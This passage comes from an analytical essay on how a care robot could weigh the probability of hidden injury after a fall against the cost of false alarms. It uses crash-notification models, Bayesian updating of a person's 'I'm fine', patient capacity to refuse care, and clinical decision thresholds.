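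Part of the explanation may be that researchers usually fit these models to delta-v figures that investigators work out from crushed metal, while a car in the field uses its own event data recorder. Watson, Bonugli and Greenston (2023), in *Frontal Crash Reconstruction Compared to Event Data Recorders*, compared the two in 1,739 vehicles and found that the investigators' figures were 20% lower overall. Suppose a recorder shows 25 mph where an investigator would have calculated 20. Enriquez and Lee's formula then gives 2.8% instead of 1.3% for the same belted frontal crash. Wang and colleagues, who also found fewer severe injuries than expected, thought that newer cars might protect people better than the cars in the national data.

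A robot maker could easily repeat the first mistake by fitting a model to nurses' descriptions of falls and then giving it readings from a depth camera.

### From car seats to bedrooms

The method used in crash models can be applied to homes, but it needs new coefficients, because homes differ from cars much more than one set of cars differs from another. People at home fall from standing height, without belts or airbags, and many of those with care robots will be old. The predicted outcome also differs. Crash models predict an Injury Severity Score above 15, so even a perfectly calibrated one would not count a broken hip alone as a severe injury.

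Fitting new ones requires knowing what happened to people afterwards, which is especially hard to find out when injuries are hidden. Owen and colleagues had hospital records for at least one occupant in 604 vehicles, but for another 965 they had only police judgements of how badly people were hurt. They point out that someone who left without an ambulance may have sought treatment later. If a robot maker recorded everyone who stayed at home as uninjured, it would be training its model to classify slow bleeds as harmless. The maker would need to contact people again days or weeks later, including those for whom the robot never called for help.

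### Reporting a range

When data are limited, a single percentage overstates what is known. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* reports confidence intervals for models that predict moderate or severe brain injury from delta-v. For car occupants, the AUC was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.93. For pedestrians and cyclists, it was 0.73, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.89, the lower end of which is barely better than chance.

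The man's 5% is also uncertain. It was based partly on a group of 160 older patients who had no symptoms after a fall, 8 of whom had bleeds. A standard 95% interval for 8 in 160 runs from about 2.6% to 9.6%, but that accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between those patients and him. A robot might reasonably report 5%, with a range of 2% to 10%.

Better information about the event could refine this estimate. Suppose the chance of an urgent injury is 7% if his head struck the frame and 3% if it did not, and the robot thinks the two equally likely, so its estimate is 5%. If a second camera in the room had recorded the fall, the robot could replace that figure with 7% or 3%.

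The two kinds of rule would use the range differently. For a single choice between calling and not calling, an expected-harm rule needs only the average, provided it is unbiased. A precautionary rule might act on the 10% figure, on the grounds that nobody has shown the lower ones to be right. When the whole range lies on one side of the call threshold, the man gets the same response under either rule.

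## Whether to accept a person's statement that they are unhurt

The robot asks the man by the bed how he feels, and he says, "I'm fine." Several recent systems ask similar questions. The care robot in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) halts and starts a verbal check when it detects a fall. The bedside robot in *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) asks a question when a person's posture looks worrying, though in a small test it silently missed some cases and prompted some people unnecessarily. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) argues that asking could shorten the time people spend on the floor. Deciding what the robot should do with the answer is harder, unless it simply stands down at "okay", as the robot dog of Meng and colleagues does.

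A person who says "I'm fine" may be reporting that they are unhurt, declining help, or both. The robot can treat the report as evidence and discount it if it is unreliable, but a refusal of help may limit what the robot is allowed to do even if it has good reason to think the person is hurt. A person can also give evidence of an injury while refusing help, as in "my head is splitting, but don't you dare call anyone," and software with a single "okay" command cannot record both.

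### How much a denial should lower the estimate

Bayes' rule updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Here it depends on how often injured people would say they are fine, compared with how often uninjured people would:

P(injured, given "I'm fine") = P("I'm fine", given injured) × P(injured) / P("I'm fine")

If 10,000 men had the same fall, each with the 5% chance of an urgent injury assumed earlier, about 500 would be injured and 9,500 would not. If 30% of the injured men and 95% of the uninjured men said they were fine, that group would include 150 injured and 9,025 uninjured men. The chance that a man in the group was injured would be 150 in 9,175, or about 1.6%. If 70% of the injured men said they were fine, the chance would be 350 in 9,375, or about 3.7%.

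| Share of injured people who would say they are fine | Chance of injury if he says he is fine | Chance of injury if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6% | 42% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, injured and uninjured people are equally likely to say they are fine, so the answer is no evidence either way. In the other two rows, a denial lowers the estimated probability of injury by a few percentage points at most, while any other response raises it greatly. The robot therefore gains more by drawing out a complaint than by getting a reassurance.

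Two hospital studies described earlier allow a rough check of these illustrative shares, if having no symptoms can stand in for saying "I'm fine". Among the older Europeans Dubucs and colleagues followed, 21% of those with significant bleeding in the skull had no symptoms, compared with 55% of the others. Those shares would lower the man's 5% to 1.9%. In the smaller group Schindler and colleagues reviewed, the shares were 47% and 72%, which would lower it only to 3.3%.

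Both results fall between 1.6% and 3.7%. But hospital staff had asked about particular symptoms and could notice confusion themselves, so a robot should probably give less weight to a bare "I'm fine."

The starting estimate was also uncertain, ranging from 2% to 10%. After a denial, the range is 0.6% (starting at 2%, with 30% of injured people denying it) to 7.6% (starting at 10%, with 70% denying it). A robot that reported only "1.6%" would leave out most of this uncertainty.

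### When the absence of pain has proved reliable

Doctors do sometimes rely on the absence of pain, and neck injuries are the best-studied example. The National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS) tested a rule for deciding which patients could safely go without neck X-rays after a blunt injury. *Validity of a set of clinical criteria to rule out injury* (2000) reports the results for 34,069 patients at 21 US centres. A patient counted as low-risk only if all five of these conditions held:

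- no tenderness along the midline of the neck
- no focal neurological deficit, such as weakness in one arm
- normal alertness
- no intoxication
- no painful injury elsewhere that could distract from the neck

The rule identified all but 8 of the 818 patients who had a neck injury, and only 2 of those 8 had an injury that the researchers had defined in advance as clinically significant. A patient's chance of a neck injury was 2.4% before the test and about 0.2% among the 4,309 patients who met every condition. Meeting every condition therefore cut the odds about thirteenfold, whereas "I'm fine" cuts them about threefold in the more optimistic of the two cases above.

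The last three conditions establish that the person would notice pain and could report it, but they give no information about the neck. This strictness meant that the rule cleared only about one patient in eight. A care robot that took the same approach would also have to treat many denials of pain as uninformative, because the speaker was drowsy, had been drinking, or had a badly bruised hip.

A robot also can't copy the NEXUS rule exactly, because a clinician has to press on the patient's neck to check for tenderness rather than rely only on what the patient volunteers. The rule also doesn't cover injuries to the skull or the spleen.

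Even clear-headed people may feel no pain at first. *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005) reproduces the abstract of a study of 138 alert, rational and coherent patients at an emergency clinic. Fifty-one of them (37%) said they had felt no pain when the injury happened. For most of these the pain came within an hour, but for some it took nine hours or more. The researchers excluded people with life-threatening injuries, so the figure may not apply to the people a robot most needs to find. The study also excluded anyone who felt nothing and stayed at home, because it only covered people who came to the clinic.

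### People who hide an injury or don't recognise it

Diagnosing concussion still depends heavily on athletes disclosing their symptoms, as *Context Matters* points out, and many don't. *Pilots and athletes* cites studies in which between 30.5% and 69% of concussions went unreported. These figures are close to the 30% and 70% used above only by coincidence. Not reporting an injury also differs from denying it when asked, and some of these athletes might have answered a direct question truthfully.

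An injured person may say "I'm fine" in good faith because they have not recognised the injury. In an online survey of 1,037 community rugby players, *Unrecognized and Unreported Concussions Among Community Rugby Players* found that 32.4% had deliberately kept a concussion to themselves at some point, while 42.2% might have had one without recognising it. One athlete interviewed in *Athlete Perspectives on Concussion Recognition and Management in Gaelic Games* cried, had a headache and was sick on the evening of the injury, but did not connect any of this with a concussion until a couple of days later. Asking that athlete "Do you feel sick?" would probably have got a better answer than asking "Are you hurt?"

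An older person has different reasons to keep quiet. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. In 141 falls, the person was alone, could not get up and had some form of call alarm, but in 113 of these (80%) they did not use it. The alarm went unused in 37 of the 38 falls that left the person on the floor for more than an hour. One woman who was wearing her alarm did not use it "for fear of being taken into hospital". Another person wanted to get up unaided and found needing help annoying.

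Some participants couldn't reach the alarm, one had lost power the day before, and one thought she had set hers off when she hadn't. Many were also severely cognitively impaired. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how many people refuse help. *Fall incidents unraveled* reports a different pattern in video of 26 falls by three frail older people, who used an alarm in 14 of the 19 cases where they were alone and the researchers could tell whether they had called. Three people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that habits and surroundings matter.

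The expected consequences of admitting an injury also seem to affect what people say. The clinic patients whose pain came late mostly felt embarrassed at looking careless or worried about lost wages. *Concussion Reporting Expectation Screening in the Preparticipation Physical Examination* summarises a study of 281 first-year college athletes, in which those who thought the people around them would approve of reporting were more likely to intend to report. If a robot summoned an ambulance every time the man mentioned a sore head, he might reasonably stop mentioning it. The rule for calling an ambulance therefore affects how useful his answers are, and a designer who ignored this could end up with a robot that people always tell they are fine, even when they are hurt.

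### Voice contact after a crash

A protocol for car crashes combines a machine's estimate of injury risk with what the occupants say. A panel of doctors, engineers and emergency staff convened by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it out in *Recommendations from the Expert Panel* (2008). If the crash data alone imply more than a 20% risk of severe injury, an operator at a service such as OnStar asks the occupants about their ages, any injuries, and the number of patients and vehicles.

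Under the protocol, the estimated risk of severe injury goes down if an occupant is under 55 and clearly communicates that they are uninjured. It stays at 20% or more if nobody answers, if the reply is inappropriate, or if the occupant is 55 or over or mentions an injury. In those cases, the operator tells the local emergency call centre that the occupant is at risk of a severe injury. When the crash data imply a risk below 20%, the operator can still pass worrying information from the occupant to the call centre.

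The panel did not estimate how much a denial lowers the risk. With the shares used for the man, a denial would bring the estimated risk below 20% if the first estimate lay between 20% and 25% (with 70% of injured people denying injury) or between 20% and 44% (with 30%). For a belted frontal crash with a 50 mph change in velocity, the formula of Enriquez and Lee gives a risk of 24.6%, which a denial would lower to 19.4% even if 70% of injured people deny injury. A few words over a loudspeaker could therefore decide whether the call centre is told of a high risk, and the panel had no data to show whether they should. It recommended the protocol for pilot studies.

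The protocol's treatment of people over 55 looks precautionary. A 60-year-old's denial should lower the estimated risk at least slightly, unless injured 60-year-olds deny injury as often as uninjured ones. But age itself raises the risk, and ignoring the denial is a simple way to keep it from offsetting that increase. A robot following this protocol would ignore the 78-year-old's "I'm fine". That seems a little too strict for a robot that can also watch him stand and hear whether he makes sense, though the error is small if the true figure is 3.7% and the robot keeps using 5%.

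Not treating silence as a denial of injury is easier to defend, because a person who doesn't answer may be unconscious, have hearing loss or have left the room.

### When the person refuses help

The actress Natasha Richardson, 45, denied being hurt and refused care after falling on a beginners' ski slope in Quebec in March 2009, and she later died. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Autopsy*, the first emergency call came at 12:43 p.m. and an ambulance crew reached the hill 17 minutes later. The ambulance company's director of operations said that she refused medical attention and that the crew left after seeing a sled take her, still conscious, to the resort's clinic. She complained of a headache an hour after the fall, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The second call came from her hotel room at 3 p.m., and she reached a hospital nearly four hours after falling. The medical examiner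 found an epidural haematoma from a blunt impact to the head, according to ABC News' *Natasha Richardson Died of Epidural Hematoma After Skiing Accident* (2009).

She was apparently in the lucid interval that can precede a collapse. Because she was under 55, a clear denial from her would have been reassuring by the CDC panel's reasoning. One death is not enough to tell how often that reasoning fails, since nobody reports the cases in which skiers correctly said they were fine. Doctors said that immediate treatment might have saved her, so a wrong answer can leave very little time to act.

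It is less clear that anyone properly tested Richardson's refusal. The Daily Herald's *First medics turned away in Richardson fall, report says* states that the crew was told it was not needed, which leaves open whether the medics spoke to her.

A refusal normally binds an ambulance crew only if the person has **decision-making capacity**, the ability to make this particular decision at this particular time. McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues (2025), in *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, divide capacity into four parts and suggest questions for each:

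| Part | What the person must be able to do | Sample question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the problem and the options | What is wrong, and what are we offering to do? |
| Appreciation | Apply this to their own future | What could happen to you if you say no? |
| Reasoning | Reach the decision rationally | Why don't you want to go? |
| Expressing a choice | State a clear and consistent decision | So what would you like to do? |

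The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, uses a similar test: a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Everyone is assumed to have capacity unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. Neither an unwise decision nor old age is enough to show this. But a temporary impairment can be enough, so a man left confused for an hour by a blow could lack capacity for that hour.

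Patients commonly decline treatment or transport, on about 5% to 10% of ambulance calls by McNeilly and colleagues' estimate and 5% to 15% according to *Patients Refusing Prehospital Transport Are Increasingly Likely to Be Geriatric*. In South Korea, where an adult of sound mind may also refuse, *Emergency Transport Refusal during the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that refusals were more frequent after trauma.

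When a patient who may have a life-threatening condition refuses care, McNeilly and colleagues want the crew to examine the patient, take two full sets of vital signs, ask about drugs such as anticoagulants, explain what might happen without treatment and consult a physician remotely. Before leaving, the crew should tell the patient that they can change their mind and call again at any time. Practice falls short of this. In one study that McNeilly and colleagues cite, 32% of refusals had no record of the patient's capacity or of conditions that might have impaired it.

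The case of the man by the bed is closest to what crews call a lift assist, a visit to help someone back to their feet. According to one study in the same review, crews can treat on site more than 60% of people who fall in an assisted living facility. But McNeilly and colleagues warn against treating a visit as only a lift assist while an injury remains possible, for instance because the person can't describe the fall in detail. They say the crew should then recommend going to hospital and, if the person refuses, assess whether they have the capacity to make that decision.

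The two texts differ on what a crew should do when a patient's capacity is in doubt. If a crew thinks it 40% likely that a patient lacks capacity, the Act still presumes that he has it, so the decision remains his. McNeilly and colleagues, writing about the United States, advise a crew that is still unsure after consulting a physician to do what it believes is in the patient's best interest. Precaution can therefore mean protecting either his body or his right to choose. The Act's limits on restraint are closer to an expected-harm rule, because force must be proportionate to both the likelihood and the seriousness of the harm.

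Applying this to a robot is an extrapolation, but some parts seem fairly safe to apply. A robot should not hold the man, block the door or keep his walking frame from him because it doubts his answer. It also isn't qualified to judge his capacity, which McNeilly and colleagues leave to medical professionals. When a robot accepts a refusal, perhaps nobody has examined the man or explained the risks to him, as a crew would have done before accepting one.

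If a person who has fallen says he is unhurt, telling a nurse about the fall does not force treatment on him, because he can still send the nurse away. In a care home, where staff are already responsible for him, the robot could reasonably report the fall over his objection, as long as it tells him it is doing so. The case for reporting is weaker in his own home, where the robot should preferably have agreed with him beforehand whom it may contact and when. Without such an agreement, refusing help would only lead the robot to call someone else.

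### What the robot should ask

The questions below draw on the evidence above, but nobody has tested them as a set. They start with what happened and how the person feels, because "Are you okay?" is easy to answer with one word.

| Question | Answer that should not reassure the robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happened just now? | He can't say, or his account conflicts with the robot's recording | He may have blacked out, and his other answers may be unreliable |
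| Did you hit your head? | "I don't think so" | He may not remember, and the robot did not see |
| Do you have a headache, or feel sick, dizzy or sleepy? | "It was only a knock" | Gaelic games players used words like this for concussions |
| Where does it hurt most? | Severe pain in one place and none elsewhere | The pain may mask another injury, as in the NEXUS rule |
| Have you had a drink, or anything that makes you drowsy? | "Yes", even if he denies every symptom | NEXUS gave no all-clear to intoxicated patients |
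| Would you like someone to check on you? | "No, don't call anyone" | This is a decision about help, and says little about his body |

If the person does not want help, the robot could ask them the sample questions on capacity and pass the answers to a nurse. It should not score the answers itself. The CDC panel similarly suggested studying whether operators could collect parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale by voice and pass them on.

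Even good answers describe only the moment when he gave them, so the robot should ask again. How much the second answer adds depends on what could have changed in between. If two denials were independent, and 30% of injured people would give each one, together they would lower his 5% chance of injury to about 0.5%. But a man who says he is fine because he dreads hospital will say it again a minute later for the same reason, and the robot will have learned almost nothing. A denial an hour later is stronger evidence, because most of the clinic patients with delayed pain had begun to hurt by then, though it would still not rule out a slow subdural bleed.

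## Setting a threshold by expected harm

The man by the bed has said that he is fine. If his chance of an urgent injury was 5% before he spoke, it is now between 1.6% and 3.7%, depending on what share of injured people would say the same. Whether the robot should call a nurse depends on this chance and on how bad a missed injury would be compared with a needless visit.

### Deriving the call threshold

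Let p be the probability that the man is injured. C is the harm of a false alarm to him and anyone else affected. B is the harm a call prevents if he is injured, minus any harm the call does him. Harm that would happen whether or not the robot calls cancels out.

Calling causes avoidable harm only if he is uninjured, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Not calling causes avoidable harm only if he is injured, so its expected harm is p × B. Calling is better when

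(1 − p) × C < p × B

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + B), and therefore

p > C / (C + B)

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and that a call averts 49 units if he is injured. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%.

| Chance of injury | Expected harm if the robot calls | Expected harm if it does not | Better choice |
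|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, before he answers | 0.95 | 2.45 | Call |
| 3.7%, if 70% of injured people would say they are fine | 0.96 | 1.83 | Call |
| 1.6%, if 30% of injured people would say they are fine | 0.98 | 0.80 | Do not call |

With these weights, the decision depends on how often injured people deny being hurt, which is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

### Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds

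Pauker and Kassirer published the formula in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing H with C and multiplying top and bottom by C gives the robot's threshold, C / (C + B). According to *Two Dimension Threshold Model*, doctors were supposed to work out the threshold before they saw any patients, using values estimated from population norms. This suits a robot because its designers must also choose the weights in advance.

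In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold and treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor tests first, because the result could change the decision only in that range.

Asking the man how he feels is a test in this sense, and it takes almost no time or effort. If 30% of injured people would say they are fine, his answer can change the decision whenever the starting probability of injury is between about 0.15% and 6.1%. If 70% would, the range narrows to between 0.34% and 2.7%. His starting probability of 5% is then above the range, so the robot should call the nurse whatever he says. It might still ask, because his answer could help the nurse.

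### Counting only harm that care can still prevent

A designer could easily set B too high by including all the harm that an injury does. A torn spleen may kill someone, but a call averts only the part of that harm that treatment can still prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues make this explicit in another version of the formula:

threshold = (V × H) / (R × M)

Here M is the harm of the untreated condition, R is the share of it that treatment prevents, H is the harm of the treatment, and V is how heavily the patient weighs that harm against the harm of the disease. Suppose an untreated injury does 100 units of harm, care prevents half of it, a call does 1 unit of harm whether or not the person is injured, and V is 1. Calling for an injured man averts a net 50 − 1 = 49 units, and the threshold is 1/50 (2%), as before. If care could prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be 10%,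 and the robot should not call even if the chance of injury were 5%.

*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) also reverses this kind of calculation to find how likely treatment must be to succeed before it is worth giving. For a man with a 5% chance of injury, the call is worthwhile if care would prevent more than 20% of the harm.

Crash data suggest that the preventable share can be small. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced Automatic Collision Notification Research Report*, estimate that 28% of vehicle occupants who die within 24 hours of a crash die instantly, so a call could not save them. They also estimate that a trauma centre would have saved 21% to 25% of those whom a better choice of hospital might have helped. That range is rough because one of the two calculations behind it excluded survivors.

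B also depends on what would happen without the call. It is small if a nurse will pass the bed in ten minutes anyway, and much larger if the man lives alone and nobody will visit until morning. B can also shrink with time. Eight hours into a compartment syndrome, much of the muscle may be beyond saving, so the threshold for a call to save it is higher than at the start. A robot can therefore wait until calling no longer looks worthwhile, and a designer who allows waiting as a third option has to count that loss as a harm of waiting.

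Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice, which can happen when the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. A robot maker could make this mistake by confusing the probability of injury with the probability of death or disability. Suppose that 40% of people with an urgent injury would end up disabled or dead without a call, that each such outcome counts as 250 units of harm, and that care prevents half of these outcomes. The preventable harm averages 0.4 × 250 × 0.5 = 50 units per injured person, and the threshold for the probability of injury is again 2%. A model that predicts death or disability directly needs a threshold of 0.8%, because only 40% of these injuries lead to either outcome. A robot that applied the 2% threshold to that model's output would miss people it should call for.

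### What the 20% threshold implies

Under the formula, the expert panel's 20% threshold for crashes implies that B is four times C, meaning that missing a severe injury is only four times as bad as a false flag. The CDC report on the panel's work does not give any such weights or derive the 20% threshold.

The panel was choosing between levels of care, not between help and no help, so a weight of 4 to 1 is less callous than it sounds. An ambulance may still come below the 20% threshold, and above it the operator's warning may lead the crew to choose a trauma centre over the nearest hospital. B is therefore only the advantage of a trauma centre over ordinary emergency care. The panel cited a 25% reduction in deaths among severely injured patients treated at the highest level of centre. C includes harm to others, because the panel feared that sending everyone to these centres would make them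 less available to the people who need them most.

A care robot should not borrow the 20% figure if nobody will come unless it calls. But it could reasonably use different thresholds for different kinds of help. Suppose sending an ambulance instead of a nurse does 5 more units of harm to an uninjured man and prevents 20 more units of harm to an injured one. The robot should call the nurse if the probability of injury is above 2%, but call an ambulance instead only if it is above 5/25, or 20%. Lee and colleagues describe a 2014 proposal to split the crash threshold in a similar way. An advanced life support crew would go out with lights and sirens at a 10% risk, and the patient would go to a trauma centre at a 20% risk.

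Lee and colleagues also tried lower thresholds on the crash model described earlier. The table below applies their approximate results to 10,000 vehicles, 200 of which hold a severely injured person, and gives the total harm under two sets of weights, both of which count a false flag as 1 unit.

| Threshold | Severe cases missed | False flags | Total harm if a miss counts as 4 | Total harm if a miss counts as 49 |
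|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 148 | 98 | 690 | 7,350 |
| 2% | 20 | 3,430 | 3,510 | 4,410 |
| 1% | 10 | 5,390 | 5,430 | 5,880 |

Of these three thresholds, 20% does the least harm if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2% does the least if a miss is 49 times as bad, as the formula predicts. People who argue about the right threshold may therefore agree on the facts about the model and disagree only about how bad a miss is.

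### Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10%

An analysis of US crash records from 2002 to 2012 compared the two thresholds. The researchers fitted a model to 80% of the cases, tested it on the rest and scaled the results to annual national totals. They did this for two definitions of a serious injury: an Injury Severity Score above 15, and any single injury graded 3 or higher, which would include many broken hips.

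| Definition of serious injury | Missed at 20% | Missed at 10% | Wrongly flagged at 20% | Wrongly flagged at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 15 | 11,000 | 8,100 | 41,900 | 87,300 |
| Any injury graded 3 or higher | 18,600 | 11,700 | 55,400 | 207,700 |

With the first definition, the lower threshold finds 2,900 more severe injuries a year and wrongly flags 45,400 more people, or about 15.7 false flags for each extra injury found. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if missing a severe injury is more than 15.7 times as bad as a false flag. It is therefore clearly worthwhile at a weight of 49 to 1 but not at 9 to 1, the weight that a 10% threshold implies. The result at 9 to 1 should not occur if the model's probabilities are right.

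A calibrated model would give a ratio between 4 and 9, much lower than 15.7. The change affects people with an estimated risk between 10% and 20%. If those estimates were accurate, there would be nine uninjured people for every injured one at 10%, and four at 20%. A ratio of 15.7 means that only about 6% of the group were severely injured. The second definition gives an even higher ratio, about 22.

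The researchers counted missed injuries among "occupants" but false flags among "drivers", so the two counts may cover different people. This could explain the gap only if the false flags covered more people than the missed injuries did. If the wording is literal, they covered fewer, and the ratio looks better than it is because adding wrongly flagged passengers would raise it further.

The model may have overestimated the risk, as GM's model seems to have done for drivers in the field. Wang and colleagues report that their updated version gave 69 people in OnStar vehicles a risk of 20% or more, but only 8 of them (12%) had severe injuries. This comparison is also imperfect, because the model estimates the chance that anyone in the vehicle is severely injured, while the count covers each person separately. The figures from Lee and colleagues also suggest overestimation. Lowering the threshold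 from 2% to 1% adds 1,960 false flags and finds 10 more injuries, or 196 false flags per injury found. A calibrated model would give between 49 and 99, although rounding could account for part of the difference.

Sampling may also contribute. Each crash in the national data represents many others, so a few minor crashes with very large weights could inflate the number of false flags. Lee and colleagues excluded crashes with weights above 5,000. The published totals are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but a designer facing the same pattern should correct the probabilities before moving the threshold.

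The average ratio for everyone flagged can hide this problem. Bahouth, Digges and Schulman (2012), in *Influence of injury risk thresholds on the performance of an algorithm*, recommended thresholds of 10% for frontal crashes and 5% for side crashes. About 20% of the crashes flagged at these thresholds involved serious injuries, an average of four false flags per serious crash. But just above the thresholds, there should be about 9 false flags per serious frontal crash and 19 per serious side crash, and these are the crashes that changing a threshold affects.

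Separate thresholds for frontal and side crashes are also hard to justify by expected harm. A 7% risk of the same injury deserves the same response in either kind of crash, unless side-impact injuries are more treatable or the model underestimates them. Two thresholds may help to find a similar share of injuries in both kinds of crash, but that is a different goal from reducing expected harm.

False flags may also have done less harm than the totals suggest. In the comparison of the 10% and 20% thresholds, the researchers expected that rescue services would already have been sent to crashes above 10% because of the visible damage. A false flag would then change the urgency of the response or the choice of hospital, but not whether an ambulance was sent.

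### Disagreement about the weights

Nobody has agreed how many needless visits are as bad as one missed bleed. The 49 in the running case is invented, and a different number could reverse the decision.

The robot's designers may not need an exact value for B/C. Calling is better whenever B/C exceeds the odds against injury. For the man by the bed, those odds are 19 to 1 before he answers, about 26 to 1 if his chance of injury has fallen to 3.7%, and 60 to 1 if it has fallen to 1.6%. Staff who think a missed injury is at least 100 times as bad as a needless visit can therefore agree to call in all three cases. Staff whose answers range from 30 to 80 can agree to call in the first two, but still disagree about whether a missed injury is bad enough to justify calling in the third.

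The same method applies to the 1,620 older Europeans who hit their heads. The stricter rule found 15 more bleeds and raised 182 more false alarms, so it is worth using if finding a bleed averts more than about 12 times the harm of a needless scan. Only 5 of the 72 patients with bleeds needed urgent neurosurgery, so if surgery were the only useful treatment, each operation would have to avert about 175 times the harm of a needless scan.

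Experts can also agree on a threshold in advance. *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* describes how specialists in England used surveys and round-table meetings to agree on the purpose and target threshold of a tool for ambulance crews. Patients and the public took part through focus groups. A care home could do this on a smaller scale with residents, families and nurses.

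Explicit weights can produce an uncomfortable answer. *Developing a national triage tool for use in NHS regional trauma* modelled triage with a limit of £20,000 for each extra year of life in full health. The most cost-effective tool had a sensitivity of 28%, so it would miss nearly three-quarters of the people it was meant to find. This result depended on assumptions about how much major trauma centres cost and how well they work. Someone who finds it unacceptable can challenge those assumptions or the £20,000 limit, which would be harder if a committee had announced only a cut-off.

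Sometimes a threshold does not match its designers' stated values. *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction* describes a British model for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. The researchers write that missing such a crash is substantially worse than a false alarm, but they chose a threshold of 35%, which implies that it is only about 1.9 times as bad. They chose the threshold using a score that balances sensitivity against the share of alarms that are correct, not by comparing the harms of the two errors. The model's probabilities also seem too high, because only 32.8% of the flagged crashes were serious, when at least 35% should have been. Judging by the actual counts, lowering the threshold to 30% would produce about three false alarms for each extra serious crash found, so the researchers were in effect treating a missed crash as roughly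 three times as bad as a false alarm.

### Errors in the probability

A small error in p can reverse the decision when p is close to the threshold. The estimate of p for the man could easily be wrong by that much, because after his denial it ranges from 0.6% to 7.6%, and the threshold is 2%.

But mistakes close to the threshold are also the least harmful. With C = 1 and B = 49, the expected harm from choosing wrongly is 50 times the difference between the true probability of injury and 2%. If the true probability is 2.5% and the robot estimates 1.5%, it wrongly stays silent, and the expected harm is 0.25 units. If the true probability is 10%, the expected harm from staying silent is 4 units. Large errors are therefore the main danger, and hidden injuries make them more likely.

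Uncertainty can favour calling. If the man's true chance of injury is 0.6%, calling causes 0.7 units more expected harm than not calling. If it is 7.6%, not calling causes 2.8 units more, which is four times as much. If these are the only two possibilities, the robot should therefore call when it gives the higher figure more than a one-in-five chance of being right. This partly gives defenders of precaution what they want, without assuming the worst. It does not help if the range is wrong, for example because the designers never considered a kind of injury missing from their records.

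Better sensors or questions would help more than a perfectly chosen threshold. Moving the threshold reduces missed injuries but adds false alarms, or the reverse, while telling injured people from uninjured ones more accurately can reduce both. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions* compares the cost-effectiveness of an intervention on the decision threshold with one on "perceptual sensitivity".

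### Who bears the harm and who chooses the weights

Averages can hide poor results for one group. In *Estimated Triage Improvement and Societal Cost Savings with Nationwide Implementation*, Stitzel, Weaver and colleagues evaluated a Toyota-funded crash algorithm that recommends whether to take someone to a trauma centre. The share of severely injured people it missed ranged from 3% in crashes on the side away from the occupant to 16% in rollovers. The algorithm would have missed 232 severely injured people overall, compared with 309 under real triage decisions, but in rollovers it would have missed 141, compared with 106. A rule that only adds up harm would accept the extra misses in rollovers because the total fell. Stitzel and colleagues caution that the samples were small for everything except frontal crashes.

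A designer can check missed injuries separately for each group and improve the estimates where they are worst. For a care robot, the groups might include people with dementia, who may be unable to answer its questions, and people whose skin colour makes a camera less reliable. If the estimates are equally good for everyone and one group still does worse, the designer has to decide whether to give harm to that group extra weight in the formula, and how much.

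The formula also fits best when one person bears both kinds of harm. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) notes that medical uses of decision analysis had mainly concerned an individual's choice, not a group's. A patient deciding whether to take a drug, for example, would experience both its benefits and its side effects. But when a robot calls a nurse, the man might benefit while another resident waits longer for her. C also grows if repeated false alarms make staff slower to respond.

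The man's own values can still enter the calculation. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, V can differ from one patient to the next. If he dreads being fussed over and weighs a needless visit three times as heavily as the designers assumed, his threshold rises from 2% to 6%, and the robot should not call at 5%. It would be sensible to ask him about this before he falls, but he can speak only for the part of C that falls on him, not the part that falls on the resident who waits.

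The person who chooses the weights may also stand to gain from the choice. Suppose a robot maker pays the full cost of every false alarm but expects to be held liable for only a tenth of the harm from missed injuries, because a bleed that appears days later is hard to trace to a fall. If the maker counts only its own costs, the ratio is 4.9 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, and the threshold is about 17% instead of 2%, even if nobody at the company intends any harm.

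An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how concern about false alarms can shape a design without anyone stating how much weight false alarms should get. According to the NTSB, when the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that the pedestrian was fully in the car's path. It delayed braking for one second, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not use it to make the collision less severe, though Uber later changed this.

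The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber's worry about needless hard braking was reasonable, since that can injure people too. But the design relied on the operator to respond during the second in which the software did nothing.

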